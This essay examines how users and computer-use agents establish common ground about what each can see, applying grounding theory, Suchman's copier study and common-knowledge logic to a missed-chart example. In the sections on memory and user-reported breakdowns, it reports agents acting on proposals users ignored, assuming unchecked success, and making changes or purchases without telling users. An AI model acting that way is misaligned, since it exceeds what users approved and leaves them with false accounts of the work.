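# How users and software agents establish common ground about what each can see

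## Common ground, grounding and agents that act on a user's software

Common ground is what two parties both take to be true and each believe the other accepts. People rely on it whenever they work together, and psychologists and linguists have studied for decades how people build it. It now also matters for software agents, which are programs, today usually built on language models, that act in other software on a person's behalf, often out of that person's sight.

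Suppose a user asks such an agent to put a sales chart into a quarterly report. The agent writes, "I've added the chart to the report," and the user answers, "I don't see it yet." Both may be right. The file the agent edited may now contain a chart, and its last screenshot may show the chart in place, while the user sees no chart because they have another copy, an earlier version or a different page open. The agent's observation (whatever it has received about the program's condition) then differs from the user's view (what the user's display presents at that moment). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) that few benchmarks vary the gap between what an agent's tools show and what its user says.

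A user and a software agent can be said to have common ground, in an operational sense, when the assumptions that guide the agent's next action match those that guide the user's. This definition leaves open whether a program believes anything.

### How a remark becomes common ground

The standard account of the process is psychological. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) start from activities such as playing a piano duet. The two players have to agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's timing. Both kinds of coordination draw on common ground, which the players must update moment by moment. Clark and Brennan call this updating grounding when it happens in conversation, where the participants exchange evidence until what one of them said has become part of what they share.

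Saying a sentence is not enough to achieve this. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. "Have a car?" she says. "Yeah," says Alan, and Barbara answers "No". Alan's first turn was an interrogative sentence, but Barbara had not taken in the end of it, so he did not succeed in asking her anything until his "Yeah" two turns later.

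Clark and Brennan describe such exchanges with a model from Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), in which a contribution has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker presents an utterance, assuming that if his partner gives strong enough evidence, he can believe she understands it. In the acceptance phase, she gives that evidence, assuming that he will believe she understands once he registers it. Barbara's "have a car?" is part of the acceptance phase of Alan's question. It is also a small presentation of her own, which Alan accepts with "yeah", so contributions can nest inside one another.

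Clark and Brennan distinguish four states that an addressee may believe she is in at the end of a presentation. In state 0, she did not notice that the speaker said anything. In state 1, she noticed but did not hear the words correctly. In state 2, she heard the words correctly but did not understand what he meant by them. In state 3, she understood. She can be in different states for different parts of a sentence. Barbara seems to have believed she was in state 3 for most of Alan's question and in state 2 for its final phrase.

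When an agent writes "I've added the chart to the report," a user who has closed the chat window is in state 0 with respect to that message. A user who has read it but is working on two reports, and cannot tell which one the agent means, is in state 2. The reply "I don't see it yet" suggests state 3, since it is a sensible response to the claim. But the states record what the user believes about her own understanding, and a user who takes "the report" to mean some other file will still believe she has understood. Acceptance in this model also means only accepting that one has understood the claim, which does not require agreeing with it. After the user's reply, both parties may know exactly what the agent claimed, while the presence of the chart is still not part of their common ground.

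In Clark and Brennan's account, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, most often acknowledgements ("uh huh", a nod), a relevant next turn such as an answer to a question, or continued attention. If they watched only for negative evidence, meaning signs that the partner misheard or misunderstood, they would accept a good deal that they had little reason to accept. A relevant answer or a steady gaze also needs no separate acceptance, which prevents an infinite regress in which every "uh huh" needs its own "uh huh" before the conversation can move on.

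By this standard, a user's silence after a completion report (the agent's statement that a task is done) is weak evidence that the user has seen or accepted the report. The user may have read it and been satisfied, or may have been away from the computer.

Agents with long-term memory often treat such silence as consent. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant makes the same proposal, for instance to turn down future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts the proposal in one history and moves on without responding in the other. An agent scored on a pair only if it later acted in the first case and asked in the second. Across four models and six memory conditions, the best combinations got 23% of pairs right. Adding more of the assistant's past proposals to the model's context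 tended to make results worse. With one memory system, the share of ignored proposals that a Qwen model carried out rose from 26% to 53%. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, an agent that carries out an ignored proposal is treating a presentation as a finished contribution. The four models were small, fast versions, so larger ones may well do better.

### How much understanding is enough

Understanding is never perfect, so people need a point at which to stop checking. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion, which is met when both parties believe that the addressee has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The level of understanding required depends on the purpose. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, which Brennan co-wrote: perfect accuracy in air traffic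 control and polite engagement in a checkout line. "I've added the chart" may be enough for a user who will look at the draft next week, but a user about to email the report to a client needs more.

The two parties may also set different criteria for when something has been understood. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching a five-year-old boy to work a machine. The father keeps testing him long after the boy is sure he understands.

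When precision matters, people use special techniques to confirm that they understand each other. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. An expert helping a novice assemble a pump names the spout and waits for an "okay" before explaining where to put it, because the instruction makes no sense unless both have the same part in mind. "The report" in the agent's message also needed this kind of confirmation, but the agent continued without it.

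All this checking takes work. Clark and Brennan argue that participants try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until they have both accepted it. This principle of least collaborative effort, which they take from earlier work by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, replaces the older view that speakers try to produce the shortest utterance that will do. It explains why people blurt out half-formed descriptions and let a partner help finish them. It also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own mistakes, since a correction from the other side usually takes extra turns.

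The principle implies that a short message from an agent can make an exchange take more effort overall. A terse completion report saves the agent almost no work, but it may leave the user searching forty pages for a chart. Human partners tend to shift the work between them in such cases, and Zeng and colleagues note that one may work harder to make up for what the other finds difficult.

It is doubtful, on present evidence, that language models become more efficient in the same way. Zeng and colleagues had 89 pairs match pictures of baskets over four rounds, with one partner describing each basket and the other picking it out. Human pairs gained about 4 percentage points of accuracy per round while using fewer words. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies lost about 5 points per round, and humans who took directions from the model lost about 15. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning to keep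 replies quick, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the results may not apply to language models in general.

### What a computer-use agent does

A computer-use agent is a software agent that operates applications made for people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, distinguish two sorts. Graphical agents receive screenshots and act with mouse and keyboard, while command-line agents read text output and type commands. Both repeat one cycle: observe the state of the computer, choose an action, observe the effect. In the notation of the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), the agent picks its next action as

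$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

where $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ the current observation, $m_t$ whatever the agent has retained from earlier steps, and $\pi$ the rule, in practice a language model, that turns these into a choice.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes how a model operates a computer. The developer's application passes the user's request to the model, which replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at given coordinates. The application performs them on a virtual machine and sends back the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model replies with text and requests no further action, and the user reads that text. A screenshot comes back as an image, but for a click or a typed sentence the application may return just "OK". Between screenshots, the agent is therefore working partly on assumption,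 and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes, without checking, that its actions succeeded.

The formula has no term for the user's view. The agent receives information about the user's display only if it is included in $g$, $o_t$ or $m_t$, and in a plain chat the user has to type it. The message "I don't see it yet" may be the first information the agent has received all session about what the user can see.

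### The other meaning of "grounding"

In research on computer use, "grounding" usually means tying an instruction to a place on the screen, not establishing common ground with the user. In the "Observe-Ground-Act-Verify" loop that *Tactile* (2026) describes, for example, the second step selects the button or field to act on. Models have become good at this. The strongest open models that Yuan, Yao and colleagues tested in *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) score 93 to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark that counts a click as correct if it lands inside a marked box. When Yuan and colleagues executed the rejected clicks on two live web applications, about a fifth on one and a third on the other did the same thing as clicking the target. But the benchmark doesn't test what happens after the click, so the user of an agent with a perfect score could still see no chart.

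Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, trace the two meanings of "grounding" to two research communities. Language-technology researchers use the word for any linking of text to data or images, whereas cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two parties establish the information they need to share. The paper describes this as a difference between static and dynamic grounding. In static grounding, a person asks about the weather, the agent queries a database, and both treat the database as the truth. In dynamic grounding, the two ask and confirm until they have common ground to work from. The exchange about the chart starts as static grounding, with the agent reporting from its own copy as though that settled the matter. It becomes dynamic when the user's reply shows that it does not.

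The two senses of grounding are connected. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that speakers who want to settle what a word refers to have to negotiate it with each other, which takes grounding in the conversational sense. This sense is the one that matters between users and agents, but it has been studied less. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites a survey of 448 papers that found few methods for evaluating conversational grounding in language models.

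### A chat window beside a remote browser

Grounding also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties, which they call constraints, that a medium may have or lack. Face-to-face conversation has the first six in the table below. Typed conversation between two terminals, the closest 1991 equivalent of a chat window, has cotemporality, sequentiality and reviewability.

An agent with a remote browser works in a different place from the user. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a typical arrangement, in which ChatGPT gets its own browser on a separate computer, with its own cookies and signed-in sessions and no access to the tabs open on the user's machine. The user follows progress in the chat, and the task can continue after they shut their laptop. This arrangement scores as follows on the eight constraints.

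| Constraint | What it requires | Chat beside a remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both parties share the same surroundings | Absent: the work happens on another computer |
| Visibility | Each party can see the other | Mostly absent: the user gets messages and some screenshots, and the agent has no picture of the user's screen |
| Audibility | The parties communicate by speaking | Absent in typed chat |
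| Cotemporality | A message arrives at about the time its sender produces it | Present while the user watches, lost once they leave |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Largely absent: the parties take typed turns |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order, with nothing unrelated in between | Present for messages, though the agent's clicks fall between them |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over messages | Present for the words, not necessarily for the page they describe |
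| Revisability | The sender can revise in private before sending | Present for messages, absent for a click once made |

The lack of copresence and visibility causes the most trouble. Clark and Brennan defined visibility for people, and they noted that callers on video may see each other without seeing what the other is doing or looking at. An agent has no face to see, so what matters is being able to see the work. Chandu and colleagues adapt the constraint to require that the data be visible to "the agent and/or human". This is too lenient for the chart, because it would be met even if only the agent could see the chart, which is the situation the user is complaining about.

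Agents also cannot always see what users do. OpenAI explains on its help pages that ChatGPT agent captures no screenshots while a user controls its browser, for example to log in. This protects passwords but leaves a gap in what the agent observes.

When a medium lacks one of these properties, people use other techniques, and the costs shift. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs, several of which rise here. Display costs rise because the agent has to describe where a chart is, whereas a colleague at the next desk would point at it. Understanding costs rise because the user must work out which document, and which version of it, the message is about. Asynchrony costs rise because neither side can time an "okay" to the exact step it refers to. Fault costs rise because one failure tends to undermine what follows. An agent that wrongly assumes the chart is in place may write two paragraphs discussing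 it, and by the time the user reads the message and objects, the repair may have to cover those paragraphs as well as the chart.

The agent produces text with almost no effort, and a user who has walked away does not mind the wait. Claims are therefore much easier for the agent to make than for the user to check.

Other arrangements restore some of the common ground lost with a remote browser. OpenAI also offers a browser inside its desktop app, where the user can follow and annotate pages while the agent works. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, an agent can also work in the apps on the user's computer, and a Mac user can attach a screenshot of the frontmost window to the chat, along with any text the app makes available. A user who attached the window containing the report would show the agent the page without the chart.

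## Where the user's view and the agent's view come apart

### From the stored report to the user

An edit to a document passes through several stages before a person knows about it. In the sales chart example, the agent's edit changes a stored record on a server or a disk. The user's program works from its own copy of that record, loaded when she opened the report and updated from time to time. The program draws the copy as pages, but her window fits only about one of the forty, and she looks at only part of what it shows. She then has to interpret what she notices, for instance by deciding whether a new block of coloured bars is the chart she asked for.

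A chart can go missing at any of these stages, and the result looks much the same to her each time.

### From the stored report to the agent

The agent learns about the same record through other channels. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such agents fail in real software, lists screenshots, page structure, accessibility data, text recognition, files and tool replies.

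A tool reply, such as the "OK" after a click, describes the command and may contain nothing about the page. An agent can open the saved file and find a chart in it without learning how the user's program will draw it. Page structure is the tree of elements from which a browser draws a page, and it often includes elements that are hidden or out of sight. The accessibility tree is a simpler version that browsers and operating systems build for screen readers, with the name, role and state of each control. A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, but it normally shows the agent's own display at a single moment. The model still has to interpret any of these sources to reach a conclusion such as "the chart is in place".

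Even an agent with all these channels can miss what matters, because control of software is, in the review's words, "only weakly synchronized". Windows change on their own. A permission prompt may appear after the agent has made its plan, and a tool's state may become visible only after a call to it succeeds. A short delay can also cause a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which something changes after the agent checks it and the agent acts on the old result.

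### One state, two observations

Both chains start from the same stored state, so one notation can describe them. Let $s_t$ be that state at time $t$, including every document, duplicate and saved version that either party might be working from. The user's view $v_t$ and the agent's observation $o_t$ are then

$$v_t = W_u\big(C_u(A_u(s_{t-d_u}))\big), \qquad o_t = W_a\big(C_a(A_a(s_{t-d_a}))\big)$$

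where $u$ marks the user and $a$ the agent. The formulas read from the inside out:

- $d$ is the delay, meaning the age of the information.
- $A$ is access. It picks out the copy, and the parts of it, that someone's account, device and program can reach.
- $C$ is the channel, which turns this content into some form, such as drawn pages for the user or page structure for the agent.
- $W$ is the window, which lets through only a portion: the visible part of a page, the frame of a screenshot, or the lines that a tool returns.

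Finally, each party interprets what has arrived, giving $I_u(v_t)$ for the user and $I_a(o_t)$ for the agent. For the user, this step includes noticing what has arrived.

The raw inputs almost always differ, since a drawn page has little in common with a tree of elements. Most of these differences are harmless, so a definition needs some test of importance. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, counts a divergence in meaning as a misunderstanding only when it passes a threshold of materiality, which depends on its effect on what people do. The same test works for views. Let $q$ be a question on which the task turns, such as whether the chart is in the report. A view mismatch exists when

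$$q(I_u(v_t)) \neq q(I_a(o_t))$$

and the answer affects what either party should do next. If the two displays use different fonts, that is no mismatch for a user who wants a chart, but it is one for a user who has just asked for a new font. The definition covers disagreement only. If the user and the agent both look at a draft while the client has an older version, their answers match and both are wrong about what the client will read.

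The user's view and the agent's view can differ in five ways, one for each term: time ($d$), place ($A$), channel ($C$), visibility on screen ($W$) and interpretation ($I$).

### Nine ways to not see a chart

Suppose the user has the report open at page 14 on her laptop, and her program fetches changes at the start of every minute. The agent works in a browser on another computer. At 10:02:10 it inserts a chart on page 14, and the application saves it. At 10:02:12 the agent takes a screenshot that shows the chart, and at 10:02:15 it writes, "I've added the chart to the report." At 10:02:30 the user answers, "I don't see it yet."

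By then her copy is 30 seconds old and the agent's screenshot is 18 seconds old. When only the delays differ, the two disagree about a change that happened at time $t_c$ if

$$t - d_u < t_c \le t - d_a$$

The change came at 10:02:10, after her last update at 10:02:00 and before the agent's last look at 10:02:12. The chart appears when her program fetches the change at 10:03:00.

Other causes are harder to recover from. In every row of the table after the first, her program fetches changes immediately, and one other detail is different.

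| Kind | What happened | If both simply wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Her program last fetched changes at 10:02:00 | The chart appears at 10:03:00 |
| Time | A colleague restored yesterday's version at 10:02:20, so the agent's screenshot is a stale observation: correct when made, and no longer | There is still no chart |
| Place | The agent put the chart into a duplicate of the report | She never sees it |
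| Place | The agent edited the draft, and her account can open only the version published at 09:30 | The chart appears if someone publishes the draft |
| Channel | The file contains the chart, but her program cannot draw that type and leaves a white space | The space stays white |
| Visibility | Her window is at page 1 | She sees it only if she scrolls |
| Interpretation | The chart has been on her screen since 10:02:11, but she is reading the paragraph above it | She may notice it |
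| Interpretation | She sees a chart of sales by region, wanted sales by month, and means that the right chart is missing | The right chart is still missing |
| Interpretation | The agent's click missed. The application returned "OK" because it had delivered the click, and the agent took that for success without a screenshot | There is still no chart |

The user types the same five words in all nine cases. Her "yet" suggests that she expects the chart to arrive by itself, but it is certain to do so only in the first row. A fresh screenshot of the agent's own window at 10:02:31 would not help much either, because it would show something new in only two cases, the restored version and the missed click. In the other seven, the agent would see its chart again.

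Causes can also combine. If her program is half a minute behind and her window is at page 1, the update at 10:03:00 removes the delay, but she still sees no chart.

### Suchman's photocopier

The same kind of gap appeared forty years ago between an office photocopier and its users. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) videotaped people using a large Xerox copier for the first time. The copier had an "expert help system", a screen that gave instructions one step at a time. The system chose a plan based on the user's answers to questions about the job. Its sensors detected a few events, such as the closing of a cover, and the system treated each one as a sign that the user was following the plan.

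Some of the users worked in pairs, and the tape recorded them telling each other what they thought was going on. Suchman set out each transcript in four columns. The table below does the same, in shortened form, for a breakdown in which two users want four copies of a multi-page document.

| Users' words and actions that the machine cannot detect | Actions that it detects | What the users can see | The designers' reasoning |
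|---|---|---|---|
| They seem not to read the instruction to load every page | One page goes into the feeder | "Press the Start button" | The document is loaded |
| "So it made four of the first?" One of them checks the screen: "Okay." | They select Start | Four copies, then "The copies have been made" and an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| She holds page 2 over the feeder: "Does it say to put it in yet?" | Page 1 comes out | An instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing up |
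| "I've moved the original. And put in the second copy." | Page 2 goes in | The instruction to remove the originals, again | There is a document in the feeder, and it has to come out |

The copying stalled at that point because the users were waiting for the copier to print page 2, and the copier would do nothing until somebody emptied the feeder.

A human helper who heard the users ask "So it made four of the first?" would have known that something was wrong, but the machine had no access to the question. The users checked the screen for an answer and read "The copies have been made." They took this to mean four copies of page 1, but in the design it meant four copies of the whole document, and the sentence was true on either reading. Clark and Brennan count a relevant next turn as positive evidence of understanding. The users treated the display as such a turn, although it would have appeared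 whatever they had said. An agent's message "I've added the chart to the report" can mislead in the same way when there are two reports.

Suchman concedes that a simple check for more than one page would have caught this case. Other versions of the problem are harder to test for, because the machine registers only the effect of an action, and different intentions can have the same effect.

The tapes also show the reverse case, in which users saw a problem where there was none. Another pair had asked for five copies of a bound document and found a single sheet in the tray. The copier was working correctly. It first had to make an unbound master copy, page by page, and would then produce the five copies from that. The users mistook this intermediate step for a failure. The machine had detected no problem and displayed only the next step, without an explanation. A user who opens the report while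 an agent is still working on it could likewise mistake an unfinished chart for a failed one.

Suchman closely analyzed episodes from one machine, so her evidence can show how such breakdowns unfold but not how often they happen. Robertson and Loke, in *Designing Situations*, used the four columns as a tool for designing immersive environments that take human movement as input.

The columns need some changes for software agents. The copier's users did most of the work and the machine followed their traces, whereas now the agent does the work and the user follows its traces, which are messages and perhaps a few screenshots. Agents can also read what users type, so a present-day agent would receive a question like "So it made four of the first?" if someone typed it. It normally wouldn't detect the user scrolling, opening another copy or muttering at the screen.

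### Page structure, pixels and short-lived messages

How much an agent picks up depends partly on how developers build the interface. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes what an interface displays to people from what it declares in a form programs can read. A control may be obvious on the screen but missing or ambiguous in the version the agent receives.

Gao compared sixty components, such as menus, sliders and date pickers, in plain HTML and in eight widely used component libraries. A mid-tier model completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML and between 68% and 87% with the libraries. Typical obstacles were options that appear only after a click and outcomes that leave little trace in the page structure. Correcting how the declared layer identified each element raised success from 43% to 67%. Also exposing the available choices and the current state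 raised it to 90%.

Changes in appearance mattered much less. Gao kept the declared layer fixed and gave five components sixteen visual themes and six layouts. Agents that read the page structure completed 99.5% of the tasks across the themes. Agents that used screenshots with labels marking the possible targets completed 92%, compared with 94% with standard controls. Because the labels help agents find targets, these figures can't be assumed to hold for agents that use plain screenshots.

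The score for page structure is encouraging for reliability, but it also suggests that page structure can differ greatly from what the user sees. If a theme printed the chart in white on white, the user would see an empty space, but the agent's input might hardly change.

Disappearing messages cause a different problem. Many programs confirm an action with a "toast", a small notice that vanishes after a few seconds. In Gao's tests, agents succeeded in 10 of 27 attempts with toasts and 23 of 27 with drop-down menus. Agents did even worse with sliders than with toasts. These numbers are small, with three attempts for each version of a component.

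*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people watch a screen continuously, while agents receive separate screenshots and can miss a brief notice that appears between them. If a notice stays up for $L$ seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every $T$ seconds, with $T$ longer than $L$ and the timing random, the chance of catching the notice is $L/T$. An agent that takes a screenshot every five seconds will therefore catch a three-second notice 60% of the time. In practice, the odds depend on how soon after a click the screenshot comes. The user can miss a notice too. If "Could not save" flashes up while she is reading her email, the only record of it may be in the agent's screenshots.

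Liu and colleagues recommend that designers keep important states visible and stable. They built pairs of interfaces with similar functions. One interface in each pair followed the usual usability rules, and the other added this rule or further aids for agents, such as consistent layouts and explicit controls for going back. Combining the aids raised the agents' success rate by as much as 46 percentage points without changing the models, and tests with people found no loss of usability. That figure is a best case, because the researchers chose tasks that depended on the altered parts of the interface and used fairly small models.

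### Breakdowns that users have met

Users of commercial agents describe similar gaps. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,850 Reddit posts, kept the 221 about unwanted results from agents such as OpenAI's Operator, and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. They sorted the failures into four stages: input, action, output and feedback.

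Many of the cases also fit the five kinds of mismatch. Some involved a mismatch of time, where buttons disappeared after a few seconds, before the agent was ready to click. One interviewee estimated that a single call to the model took about five seconds and pointed out that a person would have been quick enough. In a mismatch of visibility, an agent took so long to find apps inside folders that the user worried the phone would lock. Another agent mistook the brand name Yidiandian for the ordinary Chinese words for "a little bit".

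A Reddit user reported that an agent announced a move to the point (637, 20) but went to (1274, 40), exactly doubling both coordinates. This would happen if the agent had worked from a screenshot at half the screen's resolution, which would make the fault a mismatch of channel.

The failures at the feedback stage are the most relevant to the chart. Agents often did not detect their own mistakes. In one Google spreadsheet, an agent kept selecting the wrong columns, often off by one. In other cases, the agent changed something without telling the user. One agent ordered two items without notifying the buyer. Another accidentally clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost.

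Zhang and colleagues looked for failures, so their collection cannot show how common those failures are. It also dates from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Faster models will catch more of the buttons that appear only briefly, but they will need more than speed to detect that the user has a different copy of the report open.

Having the agent simply write more doesn't help either. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try Operator and Manus, another commercial agent, on tasks designed to be simple. The participants generally succeeded and were impressed, but the agents communicated an overwhelming amount, and their abilities often did not match what people expected. Users may leave even a correct completion report unread if it arrives among dozens of progress notes.

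## Knowing what the other party can see

### When both see the chart

In the simplest of the nine cases, the user's program fetches the change at 10:03:00 and the chart appears on her screen, so both parties can now see it. But the agent's latest information about her view is her message from 10:02:30, "I don't see it yet." If the agent responds at 10:03:05 by inserting the chart again, the report ends up with two charts. The agent makes this mistake, even though both parties have a correct view of the page, because it does not know that hers has updated.

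A user and a software agent may both see a chart. Each may also know that the other sees it. If each also knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, logicians call it common knowledge that both see the chart.

The standard notation appears in work on networks of computers by Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Let $\varphi$ be a fact, such as "the chart is on page 14", and write $K_u\varphi$ for "the user knows $\varphi$" and $K_a\varphi$ for "the agent knows $\varphi$". Then

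$$E\varphi = K_u\varphi \land K_a\varphi, \qquad E^{k+1}\varphi = E(E^k\varphi), \qquad C\varphi = E\varphi \land E^2\varphi \land E^3\varphi \land \cdots$$

The formula $E\varphi$ means that everyone knows $\varphi$, $E^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$, and $C\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is common knowledge. When the agent added the second chart, $E\varphi$ was true but $E^2\varphi$ was false.

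Halpern and Moses mostly use a strict definition of knowing. A party knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every situation that the party cannot tell apart from the actual one, given the information it has. This definition requires no awareness, so it applies to processors as well as people. The agent took its screenshot at 10:02:12, so by this definition it does not know at 10:02:30 that the chart is still there. A colleague could have restored yesterday's version in between, and the agent would have the same information.

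They also describe a weaker state, distributed knowledge, in which nobody knows a fact but the parties could work it out by combining what they know. This fits the case in which the agent put the chart into a duplicate. The agent knows which file it edited and the user knows which file she has open, but neither knows that these are different files. A message with the file's name may be enough to reveal this.

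A statement can be informative even when everybody already knows it is true, as the "muddy children" puzzle shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud.

Their father now says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons likewise, and when their father repeats the question, both say yes. Without the announcement, they could have gone on answering no forever. Telling each child in private would not have helped either.

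A message such as "It has now reached your copy too" can likewise be useful to a user who is already looking at the chart. She knew the chart was there, but she learns that the agent knows it too, so she can stop wondering whether the agent is about to add another one.

### Why acknowledgements never add up to common knowledge

If the user types "Got it," the agent knows that she sees the chart. If the agent replies "Good," she knows that it knows. Each message adds a level of knowledge, but Halpern and Moses proved that no number of messages can produce common knowledge if messages can get lost.

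The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two generals are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he will lose. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured on the way.

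General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. Even if it arrives, A doesn't know that, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. If none arrives, B knows nothing of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now assume that $k$ messages are not enough, and suppose that some procedure succeeds with $k+1$. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general has to attack even if the last message never reaches him. That message was therefore unnecessary, and $k$ would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no number of messages is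 enough, even if every message arrives.

Halpern and Moses trace the problem to common knowledge. Any procedure that guaranteed a joint attack would make the attack common knowledge at the moment it happened. But over an unreliable link, messages cannot create common knowledge that would not have arisen without them. In the version of this theorem in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, it can never be common knowledge that a message has been delivered. The same is true if every message is certain to arrive eventually but the delay has no upper limit.

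Some office tasks have this structure. Suppose a new price must appear on a company's website and in an email to its customers at the same moment or not at all. The agent changes the website, the user sends the email, and the connection between them may drop. No number of confirmations can guarantee that neither acts alone, although Halpern and Moses note that the generals can settle for a high probability that if one attacks, the other will follow.

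Adding a chart to a report is much less demanding, because if the agent mentions the chart before the user can see it, she loses only a few seconds. The user and the agent can stop exchanging confirmations once they meet their grounding criterion, which will rarely require more than two or three levels.

### A document that synchronises within five seconds

A known limit on the delay helps but still does not produce common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show this for a message that arrives either immediately or after a fixed delay, and the same reasoning applies to a shared document.

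Suppose it is common knowledge that a service passes every saved change to all open copies within five seconds. The user is looking at page 14, so she will see the chart when it reaches her copy. The agent saves it at 10:02:10, and it happens to arrive three seconds later.

| Time | What the two parties know |
|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | The agent knows that the chart is on its way |
| 10:02:13 | The chart appears on the user's screen, so both know about it |
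| 10:02:15 | The five seconds are over, so the agent knows that she has the chart |
| 10:02:18 | She knows that the agent knows. The agent might have saved the chart only at 10:02:13, so she had to allow five seconds from then |
| 10:02:20 | The agent knows that she knows this. The chart might have reached her as late as 10:02:15, so it had to allow five seconds from then |

Each further round takes another five seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If changes always took exactly five seconds, the chart's arrival would become common knowledge at 10:02:15.

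Halpern and Moses call the state that a bounded delay does allow $\varepsilon$-common knowledge, where $\varepsilon$ is the length of the uncertain interval. They write $E^{\varepsilon}\varphi$ if there is an interval of $\varepsilon$ seconds, including the present moment, during which each party knows $\varphi$ at some point. Then $C^{\varepsilon}\varphi$ is the weakest condition $X$ for which

$$X \equiv E^{\varepsilon}(\varphi \land X)$$

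In this state, each party knows at some point in the interval both that $\varphi$ is true and that they are in this state. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 5, and it is five-second common knowledge from 10:02:10 that the agent has sent the chart. This is enough for actions that the two must take within five seconds of each other, but not for actions that they must take simultaneously.

A timestamp helps further. Suppose the user's clock and the agent's differ by at most one second, and the change arrives labeled "saved at 10:02:10, in all open copies by 10:02:16". When each party's own clock shows 10:02:16, that party knows that the other has the chart, that the other knows this at 10:02:16 on its own clock, and so on for every level. Halpern and Moses call this timestamped common knowledge and consider it a better fit for many real systems than common knowledge proper.

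The limit also makes the user's message more informative. If she writes "I don't see it yet" at 10:02:12, the agent can tell her to wait. If she writes it at 10:02:30, ordinary delay can no longer explain the problem.

The five-second limit applies only to the arrival of the data, so it doesn't guarantee that a user whose window is at page 1 has seen it. If her laptop has gone offline, there is no limit on the delay, and Halpern and Moses proved that messages then cannot produce $\varepsilon$-common knowledge for any $\varepsilon$. It also matters whether a fact can stop being true. "The agent added a chart at 10:02:10" will always be true, but "the chart is in the report" stops being true if a colleague removes the chart. Within the same five seconds, each party could then know at one moment that the chart is in the report and at a later moment that it isn't.

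### Ann, Bob and the candle

Strictly speaking, people can't make new facts common knowledge either. Halpern and Moses point out that even the muddy children won't all take in their father's words at exactly the same moment. Yet people constantly talk as though they had common knowledge, and it usually works.

In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall tried to explain how people establish mutual knowledge, which Halpern and Moses call common knowledge. In one of their stories, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann then sees the correction and the circle, but Bob doesn't know she has. Later she asks him, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?"

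Ann and Bob both know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob thinks that Ann still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he will probably answer about the wrong film. Clark and Marshall build more elaborate versions that add further levels of knowledge about what the other person knows, and the question still fails. They argue that this can continue forever. Ann would then have to check infinitely many conditions before she could safely say "the movie", yet people produce such phrases in a few seconds.

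Clark and Marshall think people might occasionally check only the first few levels, but doubt that this is the normal method. They write that people easily lose track of statements more complex than the fourth level. In one experiment, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could handle the third level, although children of six to eight already use phrases like "the movie" appropriately much of the time.

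They propose that people look for evidence of copresence instead. Ann and Bob are sitting at a table with a candle between them. Ann sees the candle, and she sees Bob looking at it and at her. She assumes that they are looking at the same time, that he is paying attention, and that he is rational enough to draw the same conclusions as she does. From this one scene she could work out any level she liked, so she does not have to work out any of them. In general, two people mutually know $p$ if there is some state of affairs $G$ that meets three conditions:

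1. Both have reason to believe that $G$ holds.
2. $G$ indicates to both that each of them has reason to believe this.
3. $G$ indicates to both that $p$.

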